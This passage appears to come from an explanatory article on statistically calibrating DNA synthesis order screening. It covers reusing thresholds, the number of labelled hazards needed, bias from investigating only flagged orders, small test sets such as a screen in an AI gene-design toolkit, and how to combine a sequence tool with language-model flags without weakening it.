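Another of their experiments shows the risk of reusing a threshold for a different task. They set a threshold to miss 1% of matches within known structural families, then used it to preselect proteins for a slower program that compares three-dimensional shapes. The preselection missed an average of 18% of the strongest matches, and 71% for the worst query. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the two tasks define a match differently. Boger and colleagues suggest calibrating on the slower program's results instead. The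 equivalent for a provider is to calibrate on realistic orders, since a threshold set on a public toxin database may not work as well on them.

### How many labelled hazards a provider needs

The table gives the smallest number of labelled hazards needed to support a limit on the miss rate. The middle column is for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, and the last column is for 95% confidence that the screen in use meets the limit. Both columns assume that the hazards are independent and that the screen misses none of them.

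| Limit on the miss rate | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If one order in 10,000 were hazardous, a provider would need about three million orders to collect 299 hazards. If every sequence that SecureDNA denied counted as a hazard, about 73,000 sequences would be enough to collect that many. But many of the denied sequences seemed to be variants of one gene that a single customer had ordered repeatedly. A hundred variants may provide little more evidence than one, so a provider should count distinct families of hazards and keep each family within one of the training, calibration or test sets.

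Past orders are also a problem because staff usually investigate only the ones the existing tool flagged. A calibration set built from those orders leaves out the hazards the tool missed, which makes the miss rate look too low. Random audits of shipped orders could correct this in principle, but if one of 99,000 shipped orders were hazardous, an audit of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

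Providers will therefore need test sets that experts build deliberately and keep secure. EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* describes a project to develop such evaluations and reports that companies lack tools to measure how well their screening works. These sets can include many kinds of known hazard, but no calculation can show that they are exchangeable with future orders.

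Small test sets can still reveal faults, but passing one supports only a limited claim. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that design genetic changes, includes a screen that gave the expected verdict on all eight of its test designs. The screen's rules were written to handle those designs, so the paper treats the result as a consistency check, not as certification. Four of the eight designs were hazardous, and the screen missed none of them. Even if those four had been an independent random sample, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of 53%.

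### Customers who adapt

Even a valid guarantee gives little assurance against customers who adapt what they submit and how they describe it, and Hasan leaves such customers outside the scope of CRC-Screen. A low miss rate on known toxins is still useful because it makes ordinary attempts and accidental orders less likely to pass screening.

A provider can at least make sure that a new method doesn't weaken the existing one. CRC-Screen adds its three scores, so a harmless-sounding description can partly cancel a strong sequence match. It would be safer to keep every flag from the existing sequence tool and use the language models only to add more. Every order that tool flags would still go to review, whatever the description says, and any valid guarantee on its miss rate would also hold for the combination.

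Combining the sequence tool with the language models produces more false flags. If the sequence tool flags 1% of harmless orders and the language models flag 0.5%, the combination flags at most 1.5%, so reviewers would check up to 500 more orders per 100,000. A provider could test the language models on incoming orders for a few months, without acting on their flags, to see whether they catch enough additional hazards to justify the extra reviews.
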